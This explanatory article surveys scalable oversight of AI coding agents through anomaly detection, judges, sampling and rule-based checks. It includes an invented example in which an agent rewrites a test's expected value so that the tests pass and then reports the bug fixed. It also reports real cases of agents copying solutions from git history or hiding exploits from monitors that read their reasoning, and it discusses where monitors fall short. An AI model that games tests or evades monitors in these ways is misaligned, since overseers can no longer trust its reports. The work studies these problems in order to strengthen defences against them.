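# Scalable oversight through automated anomaly detection

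## The oversight problem and the terms used

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system when the evaluation its designers would trust, usually careful review by a competent person, takes too many resources to apply to every case. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running commands and editing files. A software company can have an engineer spend an hour reviewing one piece of an agent's work, but it can't do this for every piece once its agents finish thousands a day. Automated anomaly detection is one way to ration the engineer's time. A program compares each piece of work with behaviour that people have already accepted and sends the engineer only the work that differs.

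The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed five research problems on accidents in machine learning. The paper illustrated this one with a fictional office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. When unsure, the robot could ask staff whether they had lost anything, but they would not want to be asked often. Its designers would like to reward it for how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. They don't have time to run that inspection for every training example, so they use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper described a limited "oversight budget", and its main proposal was to show the agent its real reward a small fraction of the time and let it learn which quicker checks predict that reward. In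 one variant, the agent requests the evaluations that would teach it most.

By 2022 the term had acquired a narrower meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In line with that definition, its experiment tested whether a person could reach the right answer to a single question with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Ten hired participants answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a long story under a time limit. Each task had only 100 questions, and the experiment did not address the problem of having too many answers to check. Both meanings are still in use, and anomaly detection belongs mostly to the older one.

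### A coding agent that edits its tests

This section uses an invented example to introduce most of the terms. A company's billing program gives some invoices a due date of 29 February in non-leap years. The company asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The program has 40 automated tests, each of which runs a piece of the code and compares the result with an expected value. Two of them fail because of the bug. In training, the agent's developers rewarded it for the share of tests that passed at the end of a task.

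The agent reads the bug report, opens the invoice code, runs the tests, changes a line in the date calculation and runs the tests again. One test still fails. The agent then opens the test file, replaces the expected date with the wrong date that the program produces, and runs the tests a third time. All 40 pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug.

A *trajectory*, or *run*, is the full step-by-step record of what the agent saw and did. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each situation s. The same policy can produce many different runs, and in another run the agent might have repaired the date calculation properly. The developers trained the agent on a *proxy reward*, a measurable score, which here is the share of passing tests. The *true reward* is what the company wants, which is invoices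 with correct dates. *Reward hacking* is doing well on the proxy reward in a way that fails the true reward, as the agent did here.

Editing tests is a common form of reward hacking. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) cites several reports of coding agents that modified tests or tampered with the evaluation code. One general cause is that a measure can track success well until someone optimises it hard, which Amodei and colleagues discussed as Goodhart's law. In their example, a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot might then pour the bleach down the drain.

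The company could try to write better tests, but there is a theoretical limit to how much that helps. Let J(π, P) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J(π, R) the total true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy that raises J(π, P) ever lowers J(π, R). It proves that, across the set of all policies, including those that act at random, this condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same. A constant reward is useless for training. Real training reaches only some of these policies, so a good proxy may still work well enough for a while. But it would be unwise to assume that careful designers can avoid reward hacking.

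Under a later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a policy π trained on the proxy is reward hacking when it earns less true reward than some base policy, or J(π, R) < J(π_base, R). In a driving example, the base policy is typical human driving. This definition gives a natural line between hacking and merely imperfect work, but it compares averages. An agent that edits a test in one run out of fifty and makes excellent repairs in the rest could beat the base policy and so not count as reward hacking, though the company would still want to know about the run with the edited test. The looser sense is therefore more useful for reviewing individual runs.

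### Too many runs, and runs too hard to judge

The company faces two obstacles to proper supervision, which the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists as the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated. Only the first applies to the invented run. An engineer who opened the run would see the altered test within minutes, but nobody opens it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the second with an AI-written legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify.

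The best-known proposals, debate, AI-assisted critique and task decomposition, mainly address this second difficulty. In debate, two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. In AI-assisted critique, a model shows the reviewer possible mistakes. Task decomposition splits a hard evaluation into parts that people can manage. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

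They also argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. That seems right for software, where experts could understand much of the work that goes unread. They say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output, which is too strong, since a few groups have worked on this. The Google DeepMind document treats volume as a problem in its own right. It argues that even if people could determine whether any given action is acceptable, doing so for all actions would cost too much. Among the remedies it lists are anomaly detectors that prioritise unusual behaviour for review.

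Anomaly detection reduces the number of items people must review but does little to help them judge each one. An engineer who cannot tell whether an encryption routine contains a deliberate weakness gains only a hint from learning that the routine is unusual. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes, in a list of "dubious intuitive arguments", the claim that robust anomaly detectors and monitoring can handle many of the failures that scalable oversight is meant to address. This claim is plausible and testable for runs that would otherwise go unread, but much less plausible for work that is hard to judge, such as a contract several thousand pages long. The two problems are connected because reviewing time is limited, and three hours spent judging one run could have gone to other runs.

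### Anomaly detectors and judges

An *anomaly* is behaviour that differs from a *known-good reference*, which is behaviour that people have accepted. An anomaly may be harmful, harmless or an improvement. An *anomaly detector* is a program that computes an *anomaly score*, which measures how far a policy, run or action is from the reference, and flags any score above a threshold. A *judge* is a language model that is told which kinds of misbehaviour to look for and has no reference sample.

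Suppose the company has a judge model review the billing repair and instructs it to report deleted tests, skipped tests and attempts to reach the internet. The agent did none of these, so the judge may well pass the run. If the instructions also listed altered expected values, the judge would probably report what the agent did. The company could instead ask for anything that looks like cheating, but then the result would depend on what the model classifies as cheating.

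Now suppose the company has 500 accepted runs of similar repairs, and that in four of them the agent changed an expected value in an existing test after a failure. A detector that compares the new run with those 500 finds that this step is rare, gives the run a high score and flags it, even if nobody thought of test-editing in advance. The detector would also flag a harmless run in which the agent used an unfamiliar debugging tool, and a correct run in which the agent changed an expected value because the bug report asked for it. If agents had edited tests in half of the 500 reference runs and the people who accepted them had not noticed, the detector would miss the test edit, but the judge would be unaffected.

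A similar judge failure has happened with real agents. On SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks agents to fix known software faults, some agents ran the command `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, and copied the official solution from the history. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to a judge, the model Claude Opus 4.6, which classed the command as "a routine investigation step". The same judge recognised the problem when given the report that described the loophole. Zhong and colleagues argue that nobody can count on a judge to catch a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions do not prepare it for. They do not claim that judges will stay unreliable, and this example covers only one action and one judge.

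Zhong and colleagues call monitoring by rules and judges "supervised" and their own comparison of behaviour "unsupervised". They describe supervised monitoring as the dominant practice. Much of the engineering effort goes into writing better instructions for judges. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, into a detailed rubric for deciding whether a transcript contains it, but someone must first think of the behaviour to look for.

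### Measuring errors

Detectors and judges make the same two kinds of mistake, missing bad runs and flagging acceptable ones, so the same measures apply to both. The table below sorts 100 invented runs, 10 of which are bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable runs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All runs | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- The *base rate* is the share of all runs that are bad before any detector looks at them: 10 of 100, or 10%.
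- The *detection rate*, also known as the true positive rate or recall, is the share of bad runs that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable runs that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are bad: 8 of 17, or 47%.

A reviewer who reads only the flagged runs reads 17 of the 100 and finds eight of the ten bad ones. The benefit depends heavily on the base rate of bad runs. If only 10 runs in 1,000 are bad and the detection and false-positive rates stay the same, the detector flags 8 bad runs and 99 acceptable ones, and precision falls from 47% to about 7%.

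Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision all change with the threshold, but the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The 100 runs contain 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one bad and one acceptable run, and if the bad run has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUROC is 90%. Scoring runs at random would give an AUROC of 50% on average. The AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many false alarms a reviewer will face.

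Published papers do not always use these terms in these senses. Deshpande and colleagues report a "Detection Rate" that is actually a macro F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 for the bad runs and the F1 for the acceptable ones. For the table above, macro F1 is about 76%, while the detection rate is 80%. Their paper at one point wrongly describes the figure as the share of all hacks detected.

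### The assumption to be tested

With that caution, their result is one of the more direct pieces of evidence that comparison helps. They assembled 517 synthetic coding runs, 249 of them free of reward hacks, and had software engineers check them. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it was given each run alone and 63% when it was given runs in groups to compare. This set-up follows a 2022 benchmark by Pan and colleagues. Results improved when the group contained more harmless runs. This is a borderline case between the two kinds of monitor, since a language model compared the runs without labels showing which were good.

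Comparison can only help if there is a difference to find. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on this, observing that "problematic behaviors are often distinctive". They expect this because a strong model may exploit loopholes that a weaker one never finds, and a flaw peculiar to one benchmark should produce behaviour that the same model does not show on others. They add that many distinctive patterns are only differences in strategy.

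Anomaly detection has to justify the assumption that misbehaviour differs from accepted behaviour in something the detector measures, and differs enough to stand out from harmless novelty. Known cases strain this assumption. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies models that exploit a loophole without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a monitor reading the text has trouble catching them. The paper found a signal by measuring reasoning effort instead. Similarly, the billing agent's offence stands out in a record of every edit to every file, but doesn't appear in one that keeps only the number of files changed and the final test result.

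## Working out how much people can review

Whether a company needs an anomaly detector depends first on how much of its agents' work people could read without one. A simple calculation gives the answer:

reviewers needed = (runs per day × minutes per run) ÷ (60 × reading hours per reviewer per day)

Suppose the company with the billing program has 3,000 agent runs a day, each run takes ten minutes to read, and a reviewer can read for six hours a day. Reading every run would take 500 hours a day, or about 83 reviewers. Five reviewers could read 180 runs a day, or 6% of the total.

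Real volumes can be far larger. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a search of about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other internal work for signs that a model had reached the open internet. At ten minutes each, people would need about 80 million hours to read them, or 40,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Ten minutes is an assumption, and many of the transcripts may be short, but even at 30 seconds each, reading them would take 2,000 person-years.

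Published timings suggest that ten minutes is on the low side for a careful review. *Memento No More* (2025), which used human hints to train agents on office and question-answering tasks, gives the lowest figure. It estimates that someone who already knows that kind of task needs five minutes to read a failed run and identify the mistake. *TRAIL* (2025), a dataset of agent runs with marked errors, reports average annotation times of 30 minutes for a run on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and 40 minutes for a run on SWE-bench. Four rounds of checking at 20 minutes each brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators only checked errors that a judge had already flagged. The three annotators, all data scientists with over ten years' experience, still needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and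 30 for a data-science one. All these people were labelling errors for research, which probably takes longer than deciding whether a run is acceptable.

The amount to review is also growing quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, but the quantity of code still matters to reviewers, even if some of it is padding. If reading time grows in proportion, an engineer who used to spend one hour a day reviewing code now has eight hours of it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

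Figures from outside the company are rougher. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and reports that users average 20 hours a week with it. It also reports that coding agents are now active in over twice as large a proportion of projects on GitHub as they were in late 2025. Neither figure is a count of runs, but both suggest more work for reviewers.

### What a random sample can find

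A company that can't read everything can read a random sample. Let p be the share of runs that contain a certain fault. A run drawn at random is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, so n runs drawn independently are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the company needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs in one run of 100, a reviewer has to read about 300 runs. For a fault that occurs in one run of 10,000, the reviewer has to read about 30,000. At ten minutes each, 30,000 runs take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half person-years.

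By the same rule, if the company reads 300 random runs and finds no case of the fault, it can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in less than about 1% of runs. With 3,000 runs a day, there could still be nearly 30 bad runs daily.

For very rare faults sampling is hopeless. Anthropic's search turned up four incidents, which together comprised seven runs. If those were the only bad runs among the 481 million, a random sample would need about 167 million runs for a 95% chance of including one of them. (The 3/p rule gives 206 million, which is too high here because the sample would be such a large part of the whole.)

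Sampling is much better at measuring common faults. If 40 of 400 random runs contain improperly altered tests, the company can estimate the rate at 10%, plus or minus about three percentage points. Reading 400 runs takes 67 hours, and the margin is about the same whether the company has 10,000 runs or 481 million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over repeated samples, because every run had the same chance of selection. Runs flagged by a detector don't give such an estimate, because they were selected for being unusual. A random sample also needs no list of faults or known-good reference, so it is an easy way to learn about frequent problems that nobody expected.

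All of this assumes that the reader recognises the fault on sight. If the reader notices it only with probability d, the number of runs needed rises to about 3/(pd), so a reader who catches half the cases needs 60,000 runs rather than 30,000. The estimated rate will also be too low, at d times the true rate.

### How well people review

Long runs make d smaller. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and even much shorter runs are hard to read in full. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, failed runs averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (word fragments). At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at 240 words a minute. A ten-minute review would cover about 5% of it. The study's four annotators started with a model's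 suggestions of where the errors might be, because unguided reading was too slow.

Some faults also become visible only when a reader connects steps that are far apart. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the step where each of more than a thousand failed runs first went wrong. Pairs of students who examined the same run named exactly the same step in 40% of cases and came within five steps of each other in 50%. In 38% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators checked every step of long runs for errors. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

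The students knew that every run had failed and disagreed about where the trouble began, which is harder to judge than whether a run is acceptable. These results therefore don't show that people fail to notice bad runs. In oversight, however, nobody tells the reviewer in advance that a run is bad.

Agreement is higher when people check a finding that a model has proposed. Pisupati and colleagues report 0.78 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, a model drafted the labels for each failed run, then two people independently reviewed the complete run. Their kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Some of that agreement may come from both reviewers reading the same draft, in which case they would also share its mistakes.

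Reviewers can also stop paying close attention when nearly everything they see is fine. Claude Code originally prompted users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most commands are safe and a perfectly attentive user would approve most of them too.

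An experiment in the August report is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to justify making the classifier the default. A permission prompt also shows one command to someone who wants to continue working, so 13.6% is not an estimate of d for a person reading a whole run. But someone assigned to read hundreds of runs, nearly all of them acceptable, has a similarly monotonous task, and their attention would probably lapse at times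 too.

Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). These interruptions mostly reflect users trying to get their work done, and we can learn little from them about whether users would notice a harmful action.

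OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. Codex would have stopped to ask the user for approval on 720 of them, which would take 12 hours to review at one minute each. Some users respond by switching the restrictions off, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with the word "python".

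### Handing the first reading to a model

OpenAI now has a model review every pull request, or proposed code change, in its internal repositories. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, which made it more accurate than a version that saw only the changed lines. Its developers chose to let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that raises too many. The reviewer and the permission classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic are judges rather than anomaly detectors. Anthropic's classifier, for example, comes with more than twenty rules describing what to block.

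Authors change their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but an author can act on a bad comment or ignore a good one, and the figure does not count bugs the reviewer missed. Comments on code written entirely by Codex led to changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for human-written code. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots.

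People still need time to check the model's comments. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalled several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigating that it was right. She also said that people were starting to rely on the model to verify their code, and the written account calls over-reliance a serious risk. If engineers read code less carefully because a model has already reviewed it, the company gains less from the second check than it appears to.

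### When people can still read everything

Researchers and companies often call full human review infeasible, or nearly so. *Failure as a Process* describes purely manual annotation of its 1,794 runs as "prohibitively expensive", but the calculated reading time is more modest than that suggests. The table below shows the person-years of reading for that study and for three stages of Anthropic's investigation, which began with a smaller scan in July 2026.

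| Runs to read | At 10 minutes each | At 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,794 runs in *Failure as a Process* | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's July scan | 12 | 47 |
| 9.2 million transcripts left after the first filter of the larger search | 770 | 3,100 |
| All 481 million transcripts | 40,000 | 160,000 |

Reviewing all 1,794 runs is expensive for a research group, but a company with a serious reason to do it could easily afford it. Reviewing 141,000 transcripts would take 50 people about three months at ten minutes per transcript. Anthropic could have paid for that, but it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used an automated search, which missed a set of relevant transcripts. Reading 9.2 million transcripts would take hundreds of people a year, and this is the only row in the table where full review is simply infeasible.

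Whether people can keep up also depends on who does the reviewing. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. A central team spending ten minutes on each would need about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. But these changes belong to many organisations, whose own engineers can review them. Most interactive work with Claude Code is also manageable, since the median turn lasts around 45 seconds and the user is often there to see the result. Review is hardest for long unattended runs and for a developer that has to answer for how its models behave across millions of runs.

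For that developer, filtering can greatly reduce the human work. The trade news site IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers. Many came from the company's own deliberate tests. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 alerts would take 500 hours, which one person could handle in five months. But reviewers can find problems only in the conversations the monitor sends them.

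Another option is to review every action of a certain kind. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve customers. In its study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of actions through its public programming interface appeared irreversible, although Claude made that classification and Anthropic could not check it against the underlying data. If the same share held at a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, its staff would need to review 80 irreversible actions a day, which would take less than seven hours at five minutes each. That is well worth doing where one mistake could destroy customer data. This review would not have caught the billing agent, whose edit to a test file was easy to reverse and looked like routine work.

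## Choosing a known-good reference

The company with the billing program could build its reference by reading 500 past repairs, which would take about 83 hours at ten minutes each. A detector could then compare each day's 3,000 runs with them. Any mistake in those 500 runs would affect every later comparison.

A set of approved runs is only one of the possible references. The table lists six.

| Reference | What people must check by hand | What a detector can compare with it | Faults it cannot reveal |
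|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | Enough of its runs to show that it earns an acceptable true reward | Any single choice by a new agent, since the policy gives a probability for every action | Faults that the trusted policy shares |
| Human-approved runs | Every run in the set | New runs of similar tasks | Faults that the reviewers overlooked |
| Earlier or weaker model | A sample of its runs, and any exploits in them | A new model's runs on the same tasks | Faults that the old model already had |
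| Same model on other tasks | Whether the other tasks are free of the suspected flaw | One model's behaviour on different tasks | Misbehaviour that the model shows on every task |
| Other models on the same task | A few runs from each model | Different models' runs on one task | Loopholes that all the models use |
| Written policy or process description | The rules, and whether the logs contain what the rules refer to | Any run, including the first | Harm that the rules permit, and anything missing from the logs |

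Some of these references are not known to be good. Zhong and colleagues compare models or tasks without anyone having approved either side beforehand, and a person then decides which differences are misbehaviour. They acknowledge that the signal weakens when a fault is equally common in all the groups.

The trusted policy is the most flexible choice, but it is hard to verify outside a simulator. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) required a trusted policy that people had verified to have "acceptable (but not maximal) reward", and used small neural networks whose true reward they could compute. No such number exists for the quality of a billing repair. Verification also covers only situations that the trusted policy reached by itself. If a new agent has already rewritten half the invoice code, the trusted policy will still give a probability for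 each next action, but nobody has checked whether those probabilities are sensible in that situation.

### A reference that already contains the fault

Suppose the company builds its reference from past runs that ended with every test passing. Of 1,000 repair attempts, 600 are honest and pass, 300 are honest and fail, and 100 pass because the agent edited a test. The agent edited a test in 10% of all attempts but in 14% of the passing runs (100 of 700). The share is higher among passing runs because filtering on the proxy reward favours runs that exploit the proxy.

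Human review helps only with the faults that reviewers notice. If they read all 700 runs and catch half of the test edits, they accept 650 runs, and 50 of those (about 8%) still contain the fault. A detector that looks for rare steps would then treat a new test edit as fairly ordinary. It could still catch faults that are absent from the reference, such as an agent copying customer records to an outside server.

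If a model approves the reference runs, it may let faulty ones through. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 37,625 demonstration runs from an existing collection and used a validator model to remove those with faulty reasoning. The model kept 34,436, which they describe as strictly "golden". People reviewed a sample of 500 items from the finished dataset, but they were checking the labels of errors that the researchers had inserted. Their review is useful evidence about those labels, but weak evidence about whether the validator missed faults in the runs it kept.

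Reading all 34,436 runs at ten minutes each would take nearly three person-years, so the shortcut is understandable. A faster check is to read 300 of them at random. If none contains a given fault, the researchers can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 1% of the reference, provided their readers would recognise it. A fault that rare could still affect more than 300 runs, but it would be less likely to look normal.

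An earlier model can be contaminated too. If its developer trained it on the same tests as its successor, both models may have learned to edit the tests. Comparing them would then show only whether the new model does so more often.

### A reference that is too narrow

Suppose that all 500 approved runs are repairs of existing code, and the company starts asking its agents to add new currencies. An agent creates files, downloads a table of exchange rates and writes new tests. None of this is wrong, but hardly any of it appears in the reference. If 300 of the 3,000 daily runs add currencies and the detector flags them all, five reviewers who can together read 180 runs a day will fall behind on these harmless alarms alone.

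The obvious remedy is to compare each run only with approved runs of the same kind of task, but that makes each comparison set smaller. A harmless step that occurs in 1% of runs has less than a 1% chance of being absent from 500 random approved runs. If the company divides the 500 equally among 20 kinds of task, each set has 25 runs, and the step has a 78% chance (0.99^25) of being absent from a given set. The company therefore needs many more approved runs, or a detector that can recognise when an unfamiliar run is similar to approved ones.

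One way to generalise from a limited set of approved runs is to turn them into a description of the process. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this using positive examples alone. It builds finite-state machines, which are essentially maps of which step can directly follow which, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. Such a map can accept a sequence that no approved run contained, as long as each transition appeared in an approved run.

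How much the map accepts depends on how the logs name the steps. If the billing agent's log records every change as "edit file", a cheating run appears as "run tests, edit file, run tests". An honest repair looks the same, so the map accepts the cheating run. If the log separates "edit code" from "edit test", the map can show that editing a test at that point is unusual. But more specific names make more harmless runs look new. If the log included every file name, almost every repair would be unique.

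### Better behaviour is also different

Even a clean and broad reference has a problem when agents improve. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river. The proxy reward favored staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally steered better, survived longer and earned more of both rewards. Some agents instead exploited a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

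Pan and colleagues did not test anomaly detectors on this game, but with a small, clumsy network as the reference, both the skilful flying and the stationary plane would probably look abnormal. An anomaly score measures only how far behaviour is from the reference, not whether it is better or worse, so a large score could mean either skilful flying or a stationary plane.

The same behaviour can be an improvement or a failure, depending on what people want. In a simulated epidemic, larger policies introduced social-distancing rules earlier than smaller ones and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward included the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public could see much illness. Someone who ignored that cost would call the same behaviour an improvement. Measuring how the larger and smaller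 policies differ cannot settle which judgement is right.

A weak model can still be a useful reference because finding an exploit often takes skill, and a weak model may not have enough. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxy rewards, mostly by varying the size of the network, and in five cases the true reward fell as agents became more capable. That is a good reason to suspect strong agents more, but the true reward did not fall this way in the other four cases. Some exploits also take very little skill. Any model that can edit code can change an expected value in a test, so the company would need to check its weak model for this before trusting it.

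The same lack of skill makes a weak model a poor guide to expert work. Suppose a weak model fixes wrong dates in the invoice code, but a stronger agent finds the fault in a calendar function shared by several programs and repairs it there. The weak model might give a 1% probability both to opening that function and to cheating by editing the test. A score based only on those probabilities would not distinguish the best repair from the cheat. Using expert runs as the reference would fix this case, but someone with more expertise would have to check those runs.

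Efficiency raises a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues define a run as inefficient, and so anomalous, if a shorter run could achieve the same outcome. If an agent finds a shorter route to the same outcome than some of the "golden" runs took, those runs were anomalous by this definition.

Business analysts have dealt with this for years in process mining, which uses software event logs to study how organisations work. One technique, *conformance checking*, compares logged cases with a model of how the process should run. In *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025) point out that conformance checking treats all deviations equally, although some are harmful and others save time or please customers.

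Their framework, drawn from 32 papers and interviews with practitioners and researchers, starts with the easy checks: whether the log is wrong (for example, it shows a logout without a login), whether the process model is wrong, and whether the case is a justified exception. The analyst then groups similar remaining deviations and judges each group's effect as positive, negative or neutral. A company could do the same with its agents' runs. If fifty runs repair the shared calendar function, the company can make one decision about all of them and, if it is favourable, consider adding them to the reference. Practitioners who tried the framework found that it helped organise the work, but this does not show that their verdicts were right.

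### Written rules as the reference

Rules don't require a large collection of approved runs. When they describe a whole process, one common method matches each run to the closest permitted sequence and counts missing or extra steps. If the company's procedure is "reproduce the fault, change the code, run the tests", the cheating run's test edit counts as an extra step. So does a harmless check of the documentation, unless the procedure allows for it.

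Rules can also describe separate requirements. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give the example of two agents that return the same correct answer about some code, one after searching and reading the files and the other from memory. A check of the answer alone would pass both. Their rules require a search before the answer, a file read, and evidence in some tool's output for every name the answer mentions, and the second run breaks all three. Each rule i has a weight w_i, and a run's compliance score is

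C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules).

The result is the same every time, with no judge involved, but someone has to choose the weights. In their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez used a single correct run to generate the rules for each task, including which tools to call, in what order and how often. This suits tasks where the procedure is part of the assignment, but it would be a very narrow reference for ordinary bug repair.

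A rule works as a known-good reference when it describes what is acceptable, so that anything else is suspect. A list of approved email recipients is one example. A ban on one phishing link is closer to the list of faults given to a judge, and doesn't help detect other phishing links.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested rules of both sorts in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. An agent's provider promises, for example, that an email assistant will write only to listed addresses, and backs the promise with money deposited in a program on a blockchain. Software records each of the agent's tool calls with its inputs and reported result, and regularly stores a digital fingerprint of the record so that later changes can be detected. A user who suspects a violation files a claim. An independent verifier then checks the record against the fingerprints and applies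 the rule to it, using settings such as the list of addresses. If the agent broke the rule, the user is paid from the deposit.

The insurance relies on users to notice problems, but in their evaluation Hua and colleagues applied the rules to every recorded run in three benchmarks, so the results also indicate how well a rule-based detector would do. AgentDojo plants an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads, τ³-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and ClawsBench sets office tasks.

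| Benchmark | Runs with violations | Detected from original records | Detected from structured records | False alarms with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | not changed | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

The improvement came entirely from τ³-bench. Originally, customers gave consent in conversation, where the rules could not check it. Hua and colleagues added a tool that the agent uses to ask permission for an exact action, and the system stores the answer as data. Rules that used these approvals detected violations in 136 runs. This is good evidence that better logging can matter as much as better rules.

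The overall detection rates are less informative, because 60% of the violations come from AgentDojo. Without it, detection rises from 18% to 59%. AgentDojo is also a favourable test, because one rule that Hua and colleagues describe forbids messages containing the specific phishing link used in an attack, which a company would not normally know beforehand.

Of the 22 false alarms, 15 came from information that existed only in ordinary language. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and included her address in the request, but it was not on the structured list of recipients. The other seven involved ambiguous policies. One rule required agents to read a document before sharing it outside the company, and the detector flagged an agent for sharing a file that the user had named but the agent had not read. Another rule allowed at most three identical requests,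 to stop agents from getting stuck in loops, and the detector flagged an agent that reread a document several times while making a single edit.

A false-positive rate of 7.4% seems low in these benchmarks, where about 70% of the runs contained violations. If only 1% of runs contained violations, the same detector would raise about nine false alarms for every correct one.

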